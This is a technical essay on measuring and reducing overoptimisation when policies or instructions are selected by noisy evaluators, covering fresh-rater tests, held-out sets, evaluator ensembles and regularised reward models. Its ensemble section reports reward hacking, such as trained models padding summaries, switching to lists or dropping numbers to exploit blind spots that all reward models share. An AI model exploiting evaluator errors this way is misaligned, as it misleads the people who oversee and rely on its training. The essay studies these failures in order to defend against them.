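In the example of the two invented cars, luck raised car A's rating by 8 points and evaluator error raised it by another 10. Fresh raters of the same kind, watching new clips of the same kind, would on average remove only the 8 points from luck.

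Retesting doesn't make car A any better, so it helps only if the designer is willing to change the choice afterwards. Suppose a designer retests two finalists, one truly 70 points better than the other. The search's ratings, with noise of 70 points each, would rank the better one first 76% of the time. Fresh ratings from four times as many comparisons would have half the noise and rank it first 92% of the time. The higher of the two fresh ratings would again be too high, by about 7 points on average, because the designer used those ratings to choose. For cars A and B, however, the designer would pick the wrong car even with noise-free fresh ratings.

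### What each kind of fresh test exposes

A test can be fresh in several ways, and each exposes a different error:

| What is new | What stays the same | What the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Clips and policy | Votes that depended on who was watching |
| Clips | Policy and kind of situation | Rollouts that happened to go well |
| Training seed | Reward function and environment | A training run that happened to go well |
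| Environment | Reward function, and sometimes the policy | Behaviour that works only where the search took place |

Suppose a car crashes in one run out of five, and the search showed raters clips of five runs. There is a 33% chance that none of the clips contains a crash. In that case, a hundred new raters watching the same clips would learn nothing about the crashes, but 20 new clips would almost certainly include one.

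New training seeds matter only when the designer plans to reuse the reward function rather than the policy it has already trained.

Testing in a new environment can expose some evaluator error as well as luck. Car A brakes late at busy crossings, so a test in a busy town would lower its rating. But new raters in a new town will still miss whatever the camera doesn't record. Finding those errors requires a different instrument, such as a collision sensor.

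### REvolve's final ranking

Hazra and colleagues recorded rollouts of the best policy from each method and had a new group of evaluators, none of whom had taken part in the search, compare them in pairs. The ranking for driving was:

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| REvolve | 1575 |
| REvolve with coded fitness and automatic feedback | 1529 |
| Eureka with human ratings | 1499 |
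| Eureka with coded fitness and automatic feedback | 1411 |
| Expert-designed reward function | 1397 |

The new evaluators' ratings allow a fairer comparison than the ratings from the searches, because the lucky votes that helped each policy win its own search no longer count. The new evaluators' preference for REvolve's car also shows that its appeal wasn't limited to the people who selected it.

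The ranking can't show how much the search had overrated the car. Every policy started again at 1500 and was compared with different opponents, so the rating of 1575 is on a different scale from the winning rating in the search. Including a few ordinary policies from the search in the final comparison would have linked the two scales.

The test also favours the methods that used human ratings, since the same kind of rater chose their policies and judged them at the end. If people tend to overrate some style of driving, policies that drive that way gain at both steps. This probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the versions with human feedback also beat their automatic counterparts on the coded score, the measure used to select the automatic versions' policies.

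REvolve's 11-point gap to the human driver is too small to mean much. If one more evaluator had preferred REvolve's driving to the human's, each Elo rating would have moved by about 16.5 points, putting REvolve first. The table gives no margins of error, but with K = 32 and near-even odds, the gap between two sequential Elo ratings has noise of about 75 points, even after many comparisons. REvolve's lead over Eureka is 76 points, about the same as the noise. That lead averages 59 points across driving, humanoid running and opening a door, with noise of about 43. REvolve's 178-point lead over the expert-designed reward function is more convincing.

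### How many comparisons a test needs

A simple count of votes avoids the extra noise of sequential Elo. Suppose evaluators prefer one policy to another in a share p of n independent comparisons. Near even odds, the standard error of that share is about 0.5/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The interval excludes an even split when

$$n > \left(\frac{0.98}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

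An 11-point gap corresponds to an expected preference of 51.6%. About 3,800 comparisons are needed for an interval around that share to exclude 50%, almost three times as many as in REvolve's whole search. For a 60% preference, about 96 comparisons would be enough.

These figures assume that the observed share exactly equals the expected one. In practice it will fall below that about half the time, so a test of this size has only an even chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance takes about twice as many comparisons:

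| Elo gap | Expected preference | Interval just excludes 50% | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (human and REvolve, driving) | 51.6% | 3,800 | 7,800 |
| 29 (REvolve and Eureka, humanoid) | 54.2% | 550 | 1,130 |
| 70 | 60.0% | 96 | 196 |
| 76 (REvolve and Eureka, driving) | 60.8% | 83 | 169 |

A test that fails to find a difference between two drivers doesn't prove that they are equal. With 200 comparisons and a 51.6% preference for the human, the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 58%, so either driver could still be clearly better.

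The table also assumes independent votes. If each rater makes 20 comparisons and votes by the same rater have a correlation of only 0.05, the test needs almost twice as many votes. Votes on the same clips are also correlated, so thousands of votes on ten pairs of clips measure those ten pairs very precisely but provide little evidence about how the cars usually drive. Recording more clips is therefore often more useful than recruiting more raters.

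### REvolve in new environments

Hazra and colleagues also took the winning driving reward function to two new simulated environments and trained policies on it from scratch. The first had marked lanes and a different landscape, but similar traffic. The second was the town with heavier traffic, where several cars manoeuvred around the agent. Code counted how many steps each car drove before its episode ended:

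| Driver | First environment (of 1,500 steps) | Second environment (of 1,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| REvolve | 1,146 | 135 |
| Eureka | 759 | 99 |
| Expert-designed reward function | 710 | 71 |

REvolve's reward function kept its lead in both places, so its advantage wasn't limited to the original streets. But the new car was far from human driving, especially in heavy traffic. The near tie in the evaluators' ranking therefore isn't evidence of human-level driving in general.

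Testing in a new environment helps only if the measure used there can detect the failure. In the second environment, the coded fitness score was 0.68 for REvolve and 0.75 for the human, although REvolve's car lasted 135 steps and the human's lasted all 1,000. The scores were probably so close because the measure mostly reflects speed and position while the car is still driving.

These tests changed both the training run and the environment. They show how the reward function performs when it is reused to train a new car, but not how the car that evaluators chose would have driven in the new towns. Testing that car there without retraining would show this, and retraining in the original town would show how much the result varies between training runs. No evaluators rated the new cars, so it is unknown whether people would have noticed the difference from clips.

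### How far a winning score falls on fresh questions

Measuring the drop from a winning score to a held-out score requires computing both on the same scale. Hu and Tang did this for language models that rewrite their own instructions, using code rather than people to do the scoring.

In each of 20 generations, a small Qwen model received its current instruction and four mistakes it had made using that instruction, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions each time and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they need (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before starting and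 ran eight loops in each condition.

This table gives the averages in percentage points. The real gain is the improvement on held-out questions, and the excess is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy:

| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
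| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the recorded improvement in loops with 16 questions averaged 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell slightly. Using 256 questions also produced better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K.

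The excess grew as the loops reused their questions. With 16 questions, the excess averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's own excess.

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change. One required a statistically significant improvement. Another compared each measured gain with the real gains seen in a pilot run. A third, called select-then-confirm, built a small held-out test into every decision by picking the best version on half of the questions and accepting it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half.

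Over whole runs, none of these rules beat greedy acceptance, which keeps any measured improvement. With 16 questions, loops ended on average 2.1 points lower with the pilot rule and 1.6 points lower with select-then-confirm than with greedy acceptance, but both differences could be due to chance. The significance test lowered results by 7.4 and 12.3 points on the two TREC settings because it accepted almost no changes. Across eight runs, it accepted two for the smaller model and one for the larger.

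The rules did better in isolated decisions on fresh questions, where greedy acceptance with 16 questions lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points per decision and the pilot rule did about 0.8 points better. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing questions makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. An instruction that got a lucky score is hard for later versions to beat on the same questions, so the loop already rejects many of them. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it. In the pooled comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only a benefit of about 3 points or more, so a smaller one remains possible.

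Hu and Tang found similar overstatement in GEPA, a published system that keeps a pool of instructions and revises them based on their failures. When GEPA started from a good instruction and used 16 questions to select among candidates, the measured gains were 25 points on each of TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Using more questions didn't improve GEPA's real results, because each experiment had a fixed budget of evaluations. With 16 questions per candidate, GEPA could try about ten times as many candidates as with 256. MIPROv2, another published optimiser, chooses from a nearly fixed set of instructions, and using more questions to select among them raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A reward search resembles MIPROv2 in that training limits the number of policies it can compare. Extra judgements are therefore more likely to improve the choice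 of policy than to reduce the number of policies tried.

Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. In the loops with 16 selection questions, the reported gain was then unbiased on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. The test required 128 extra evaluations, about a tenth as many as the loop used on its candidates. However, the average real gain in these loops was only 6.2 points, so one such test was often too imprecise to distinguish a useful improvement from none. Measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

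These results show held-out evaluation under favourable conditions. Code checked each answer against a known correct one, so there was no equivalent of a rater being fooled by a clip.

### Why a held-out set wears out

A held-out set works because the candidate was chosen without it. If a designer looks at the result, changes the reward function and tests again on the same set, the set has become part of the selection.

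*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the simplest version with a cartoon about jelly beans and acne. A researcher who tests enough colours will eventually find one that appears linked to acne at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 harmless colours, the chance of at least one false result is 64%. If the researcher lists the colours in advance, standard corrections can account for the number of tests.

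The problem is worse when each test depends on earlier results. If 100 rules guess yes or no at random on a held-out set of 1,000 questions, the luckiest will be right about 54% of the time. If we then reverse every rule that scored below 50% and let all 100 vote, the combined rule will be right on about 60% of those questions, but on only half of new ones. Voting combines the small advantages that the rules had on that set by luck. Something similar could happen if a reward search used crossover to combine components that had each done well on the same held-out roads.

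One remedy is to use fresh data for every test, but the amount of data needed then grows in proportion to the number of tests. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose reusing one held-out set while limiting what the designer learns from it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The designer submits a measure, such as the share of questions that a model answers correctly.
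2. The algorithm computes its average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training average. The designer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
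5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out item can influence an answer, a property called differential privacy. The designer therefore can't learn enough about the set's quirks to exploit them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of tests can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of tests that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

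The guarantee requires far more data than a reward search has. Suppose a designer wants seven answers, one per generation, each within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence overall and a budget of one. With the theorem's constants, the guarantee requires a held-out set of about 970,000 items. The algorithm may work well with much less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

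A simpler method in the same paper is to report only whether each test was a pass or a fail. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of k such answers, so the chance of being misled on the next test is at most 2ᵏ times the chance on a fresh set. Suppose a test compares two cars on 200 random road situations, and the new car passes if it does better in at least 62% of them. A car that is no better than its rival would pass by luck about once in 2,000 tests. After six answers from the same 200 situations, the chance of a lucky pass on the seventh test is at most 64 in 2,000, or about 3%.

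Human raters cast new votes on each new policy, but the raters and the roads may be the same as before. If the designer tests every generation on the same 20 roads and passes the results to GPT-4, the reward functions can become suited to those roads. REvolve's final ranking avoided this because new evaluators judged only the finished policies, and their votes didn't influence the search.

Changing the test set every generation also prevents luck on one set from building up, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better winner. In three runs in one setting, Hu and Tang drew new selection questions each generation, and the final real gain did not rise.

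## Do ensembles of evaluators help?

An ensemble combines the scores of several evaluators, which may be people, learned reward models or coded measures. It is meant to prevent a bad choice during the search, whereas fresh raters check the winner afterwards. If the evaluators make different mistakes, a policy that one of them overrates will probably not be overrated by the others, so a high score from only some of them is suspect. An ensemble gives little protection against a mistake that all its members make.

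### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For k evaluators with scores r₁ to r_k and mean r̄, the combined score is one of

$$\bar{r}, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar{r} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar{r})^2$$

The first is the mean, the second is the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple λ of the variance, which measures how much the evaluators disagree. The rules can choose different winners. Suppose five evaluators mark three cars out of 10, and λ is 0.5:

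| Car | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9, 9, 9, 9, 3 | **7.8** | 3 | 4.9 |
| E | 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 6.6 | 5 | **6.3** |
| F | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.2 | **6** | 6.1 |

The best choice depends on why the fifth evaluator gave car D a 3. If that evaluator had the only side view and saw the car nearly hit a cyclist, the mean picks a dangerous car. If the evaluator clicked the wrong button, car D may well be the best of the three, and both cautious rules reject it. A fourth car with five undeserved 9s would win under all three rules.

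The cautious rules also depend on the scale of the scores. Marking the same cars out of 100 instead of 10 multiplies the means by 10 but the variances by 100, so λ would have to be ten times smaller. The minimum makes sense only if all evaluators use the same zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that training reward models on comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one question leaves its preferences unchanged. They added a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero. Elo ratings from separate panels have the same problem, so a designer would need to align them before taking a minimum.

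### What correlated errors cost

Suppose each of k evaluators makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean adds up k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides by k²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{k}$$

More evaluators shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With σ = 1, the typical error of the mean is:

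| Correlation ρ | 5 evaluators | 20 evaluators | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) expresses the same loss as an effective number of evaluators, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of evaluators and ρ is the correlation between them. Five evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more at that correlation never raises the effective number above 1.7.

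They also apply this to a search that keeps the candidate with the highest mean score. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most √(2 ln K) times the typical error of the mean, where K is the number of candidates. For 112 candidates and a typical error of σ = 1 per evaluator, this limit is 3.1 with one evaluator, 2.5 with five whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 1.4 with five independent ones.

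The limit also holds for a search that builds on earlier results, as long as the errors still average zero given everything observed so far. This condition can fail in REvolve, because evaluators who overrate a policy may also overrate its children.

### Experiments with reward models

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large reward model stands in for human judgement. The large model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. All five members of an ensemble trained on the same comparisons and differed only in a random seed, which set the starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. In half of the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

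When best-of-n chose from as many as 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models, and up to about 75% higher with reversed labels. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. Those that used the mean score did when the labels were noisy, probably because one member with a very high score can raise the mean.

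Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Both cautious rules reduced it, but they prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its original behaviour. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. An ensemble of four or five reward models was usually enough.

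Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with reward models trained on human comparisons. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, which differed only in random seed, and then fine-tuned each one into five reward models with different seeds. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons of the kind they had trained on. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

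The reward models' scores diverged once one model was used to select summaries. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.21 points higher than a random one on the model that selected it. The gain was 1.96 points on models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 points on models from other runs. Models that shared a pretraining run with the selecting model therefore revealed 0.25 points of exaggeration, less than half of the 0.53 points revealed by the others.

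Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also chose better answers. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original language model, using the largest reward models and the mean rule. A still larger reward model was the judge:

| Task | Single model | Five models, same pretraining | Five models, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
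| Assistant's replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it could make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a general language model that had not seen these data. It also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models. But with reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, its ratings showed more overoptimisation than the first judge's.

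The choice of combining rule mattered little here. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models on the summary task. Together with the results of Coste and colleagues, this suggests that caution helps mainly when the individual evaluators are noisy.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for tricks that reinforcement learning had taught the language models, and found several that ensembles with different pretraining had failed to stop:

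- The assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% after training with the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained to be factually accurate became very short and left out numbers, since a summary that says little has little to get wrong.

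In each case, the members agreed that the change was an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble disagree about close calls near their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. For example, five reward models that have all learned to favour length will overrate a summary far longer than any in the data.

Averaging the reward models' internal weights instead of their scores doesn't solve this problem. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) did this in *WARM*, producing a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of its members. The method works only if all members start from the same pretrained model, because the weights of separately pretrained networks don't correspond to each other. It therefore can't use different pretraining seeds, which helped the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues.

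On a summarisation task, a language model trained with a weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. An AI labeller of the kind that had produced the training labels judged the outputs, so the test couldn't detect mistakes in those labels. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed overoptimisation but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging weights worked better than averaging scores, although their score ensemble had only two members.

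Their theory explains why weight averaging filters out some errors and not others. In a simplified model, each training run learns to use a given feature of a summary with probability p. Averaging the runs' scores gives the feature an influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². For a feature that one run in five learns, that means 0.04 instead of 0.2. This fits their finding that, with a quarter of the labels reversed, the averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels. But a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence, so if every run learns to favour longer summaries, the averaged model will too.

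Other researchers have built ensembles that need less computation. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers performed about as well as three separate reward models, as measured by a larger reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable add-ons resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. The add-ons change more of the network than an output layer does, so their advantage may come from greater variety among the ensemble's members.

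### Where the method stands in 2026

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the closer a proxy is to the true reward, the more of the gain from optimising the proxy carries over. It uses this result to explain why averaging reward models from repeated training runs helps. However, the correlation formula implies that averaging removes only the errors that vary between runs.

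*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a group of language models could replace a single one as the evaluator of solutions to school mathematics problems. The group's reward was smoother during training, but accuracy still improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single evaluator. The model being trained had therefore found solutions that the whole group rated highly.

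Language models can share many errors even without any optimisation against them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models in the vote may account for part of the shortfall, and a user without the answer key wouldn't know which model was best. The models gave answers rather than ratings, but a panel of vision-language models that replaced human raters might share errors too.

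So ensembles remain a useful but partial defence. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that they make reward models more robust without removing every exploitable blind spot. They also add overhead on tasks that don't need them. Gui and colleagues observe that developers apply ensembles and similar remedies at the same rate whether or not a task is at risk.

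### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreement between evaluators measures only the part of their errors that they don't share. With equal error variances and a common zero point, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected variance of the scores around their mean is

$$\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

For five evaluators with σ = 1, the expected variance of their scores around the panel's mean is 0.80 if their errors are independent and 0.32 if the correlation is 0.6. A designer who chose the panel whose scores vary less would get the less accurate mean, with a typical error of 0.82 instead of 0.45.

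No analysis of the scores alone can uncover a shared error. Suppose every rater gives one car 80 and another 70. The cars might deserve those scores, or the first might deserve 60 and every rater overrated it by 20 points. The scores would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that subtracting any amount from a candidate's true quality and adding it to every evaluator's error leaves the scores unchanged.

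Finding a shared error therefore takes outside evidence, such as a sensor log or a driving instructor who rides in the car, and that evidence also has errors. Suppose five raters have independent errors with variance 1, and a designer measures their errors against an instructor's marks, which have error variance 0.5. Whenever the instructor marks a car too low, all five raters appear to have overrated it. As a result, their errors seem to have a correlation of 0.33, although the true correlation is zero. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures with unrelated errors. The designer calculates the raters' errors once against each measure and then takes the covariance between the two sets, in which the measures' own errors cancel on average.

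High disagreement is ambiguous too. In a pairwise comparison, raters may split evenly because the two cars are equally good, because the clips are hard to judge, or because half of the raters like brisk driving and half like a gentle ride. Asking the same people again would help separate careless votes from stable differences in taste. Disagreement between reward models may also be a weak guide to error. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. In that study, collecting labels where the members disagreed worked no better than collecting them at random.

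### The panel in a reward search

REvolve trains no reward model, so its ensemble is the ten people who evaluate each generation. Elo roughly averages their votes. REvolve can't use each policy's lowest rating across evaluators instead, because each person judges only 20 pairs, far too few to rate every policy.

The two terms of the correlation formula correspond to evaluator error and chance error. If the raters are all of one kind, ρσ² is the variance of the evaluator error H − V across policies, and (1 − ρ)σ²/k is the variance of the part of the chance error Ĥ − H that comes from which raters happened to vote.

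A designer could divide the evaluators into two groups and distrust policies that the groups rate differently, but REvolve has too few votes for this. Each policy would appear about 12.5 times in each group's votes, so each rating would have noise of about 98 Elo points. The two ratings of one policy would then differ by more than 100 points nearly half the time by chance alone.

Varying the kind of evaluator can reduce error much more than enlarging the panel. If five raters watch the forward camera, with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, their mean has a typical error of 0.82. Adding five more forward-camera raters would lower it to 0.80, and an unlimited number would lower it to 0.77. Suppose the designer instead adds one evaluator with an overhead view, whose errors are the same size but independent of the others'. The error falls to 0.71 if all six votes count equally, and to 0.65 if the overhead view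 gets half of the total weight. Even if the new evaluator's errors had a correlation of 0.3 with each of the others', the half-weighted average would have an error of 0.75, still lower than any number of forward-camera raters could achieve.

The advantage disappears if the new evaluator looks at the same evidence in the same way. An expert or a vision-language model given the same clips will also miss whatever the camera did not capture, and so will five such models from five companies.

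Some instrument readings shouldn't be averaged with the ratings. A force sensor would have detected the robot pressing too hard on a patient's arm, but it can't detect whether the robot scratched the itch. If its reading counted as one vote among 25, high ratings for a policy that looked good on video could easily outweigh it. The designer should instead set a safe limit and reject any policy that exceeds it, however high its rating. This works like taking the minimum score, because one bad result is enough to reject a policy. Taking the minimum across ordinary raters would be less sensible, because the lowest of many noisy ratings is often low by chance.

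Adding raters with different tastes changes H itself. If commuters like brisk driving and elderly passengers prefer a gentle ride, a mixed panel's ratings are a compromise that depends on how many of each group the designer invited, so the designer still has to decide whose preferences the car should serve.

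## Do regularised reward models and more cautious selection help?

A designer can also keep the same raters but use their ratings differently. If a reward model predicts the ratings, regularising it can make it more accurate about unfamiliar candidates. REvolve has no reward model to regularise, but its designer could still use a more cautious selection method than picking the top-rated policy.

### What regularising a reward model means

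A reward model learns from pairs of answers or clips in which somebody preferred one to the other. If r is the score that the model gives, training lowers the average of

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Very different scoring rules can fit the same pairs equally well. Regularisation adds an extra term or extra data to the training, so that it favours some of these rules over others.

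A common form of regularisation penalises large weights. Suppose the smoother car in every training pair also keeps more distance from other cars. A model would fit these pairs equally well with a weight of 1 on smoothness, a weight of 1 on distance, or 0.5 on each. A penalty on the sum of squared weights favours the even split, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 is less than 1. If a later car drives smoothly only because it detects nothing, and keeps no distance, the even split gives it half the credit that a model weighting only smoothness would. But the penalty carries no information about which cue matters, so it favours an even split even when one cue is worthless.

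Developers who suspect that a reward model favours a particular cue, such as length, can target that cue. They can give the model one output for quality and another for length, train both together to predict people's choices, and penalise any correlation between the quality output and length. They then discard the length output. If longer answers are better on some questions, this also discards some information about quality.

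Data augmentation adds training pairs in which a cue, such as length or good writing, doesn't indicate a better answer. A developer can pad a good answer with empty sentences and label the padded copy as no better, or pair an answer with a well-written reply to a different question and label that reply as worse. Like separate outputs for quality and length, this works only against cues the developer has thought of.

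### Protecting the hidden states

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the output layer, which predicts the next word, with a new one that returns a single score. The new layer starts with random values, and training it can distort the hidden states, the internal numbers with which the language model represents a text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the old output layer alongside the new one and trained both:

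$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the simplest version, L_text falls as the model gives a higher probability to the text of the preferred answer. The hidden states must then stay good enough for writing such answers, so the model is less able to rely on shortcuts that only separate preferred from rejected answers in the training data.

The table shows how often a model with 2 billion parameters predicted the preferred answer correctly. One test used held-out pairs from the training dataset. The other two, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, contain different kinds of questions and answers:

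| Reward model | Training pairs | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| Regularised hidden states | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Regularised hidden states | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

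Regularisation helped most on HHH-Alignment and when training data were scarce. It also took less computation than training three models. Freezing the hidden states completely gave the worst results, with 63.8% on the familiar dataset, so they need to change somewhat during training.

The gains were less consistent on RewardBench, a broader benchmark for reward models. With 40,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 68.2 to 78.4. With 400,000 pairs and the smaller model, it rose from 68.2 to 70.8, about the same as for the ensemble. The score for reasoning didn't improve in that setting.

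Yang and colleagues then tested overoptimisation with up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A learned gold model labelled 20,000 pairs for training the proxies and later scored the answers they selected. With the 7-billion-parameter proxies, the regularised model raised the gold score by 1.5 and the ordinary one raised it by 0.5. With some ordinary models, the gold score levelled off or fell beyond about 150 answers. Under reinforcement learning, it began to fall early, but it kept rising with the regularised model. The regularised model still did better when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

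These wrong labels were random, whereas people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Judging by its name, the gold model came from the same Mistral family as the larger proxies, so they may share errors that the test couldn't detect. These results also don't show that people would prefer the selected answers, or that the method works as well on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

When a reward search produces more policies than its raters can watch, a trained reward model might screen them. But even the smaller training set of 40,000 pairs was almost 30 times as large as REvolve's 1,400 judgements. And at best, a regularised model predicts the expected rating H accurately, so it would overrate car A by 10 points, as the raters do.

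### Distance penalties are something else

Researchers also use the word "regularisation" for a penalty on the policy. In RLHF, training usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the language model before this training, D measures how far the new policy π has moved from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model's scores stay exactly as they were. The penalty only limits how strongly training can act on them. A developer can use a distance penalty, a regularised reward model, both or neither.

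The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each answer. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability, so it penalises a large increase in a rare answer's probability much more heavily.

In a reward search, the reference could be the mix of policies that GPT-4's first prompt tends to produce. Distance would then measure how much the search favours policies that are rare in that mix. Limiting how much code GPT-4 may change would not have the same effect, because a one-line change to a reward function can alter behaviour greatly while a long addition may do little. Wahi notes the same of changes to a language model's instructions.

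### Choosing by a shrunken score

Shrinking ratings towards the average, Smith and Winkler's remedy for the winner's curse, can also change which policy wins if some ratings are noisier than others. Suppose true ratings have a standard deviation of 70 Elo points. Candidate A is 120 points above average with a standard error of 100, because few people have judged it, and candidate B is 90 points above average with a standard error of 40. Each lead shrinks by its own real share:

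$$A: \; 120 \times \frac{70^2}{70^2+100^2} \approx 39, \qquad B: \; 90 \times \frac{70^2}{70^2+40^2} \approx 68$$

The designer therefore chooses B, although A has the higher rating. Under bell-curve assumptions, B is truly better with a probability of about 66%.

If the assumed spread and noise are right, no other rule based on these ratings gives a higher expected H, and the winner's shrunken rating is no longer too high on average. The designer can estimate the true spread from the ratings by subtracting the noise variance from the measured variance and taking the square root. If the measured ratings have a standard deviation of 99 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 70, the estimate is √(99² − 70²) ≈ 70.

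Hu and Tang tested this kind of estimate on language models' rewritten instructions, with coded accuracy as the score. When 16 questions decided which rewrite won, the winners' measured lead over the other rewrites was 5.0 percentage points too high on average. Shrinkage reduced the average discrepancy to 0.6 points. Estimates from a single run were imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 for the estimated real share, which lies between 0 and 1. Better estimates of a gain also didn't guarantee better final instructions, since the pilot-based acceptance rule, which used shrinkage, did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

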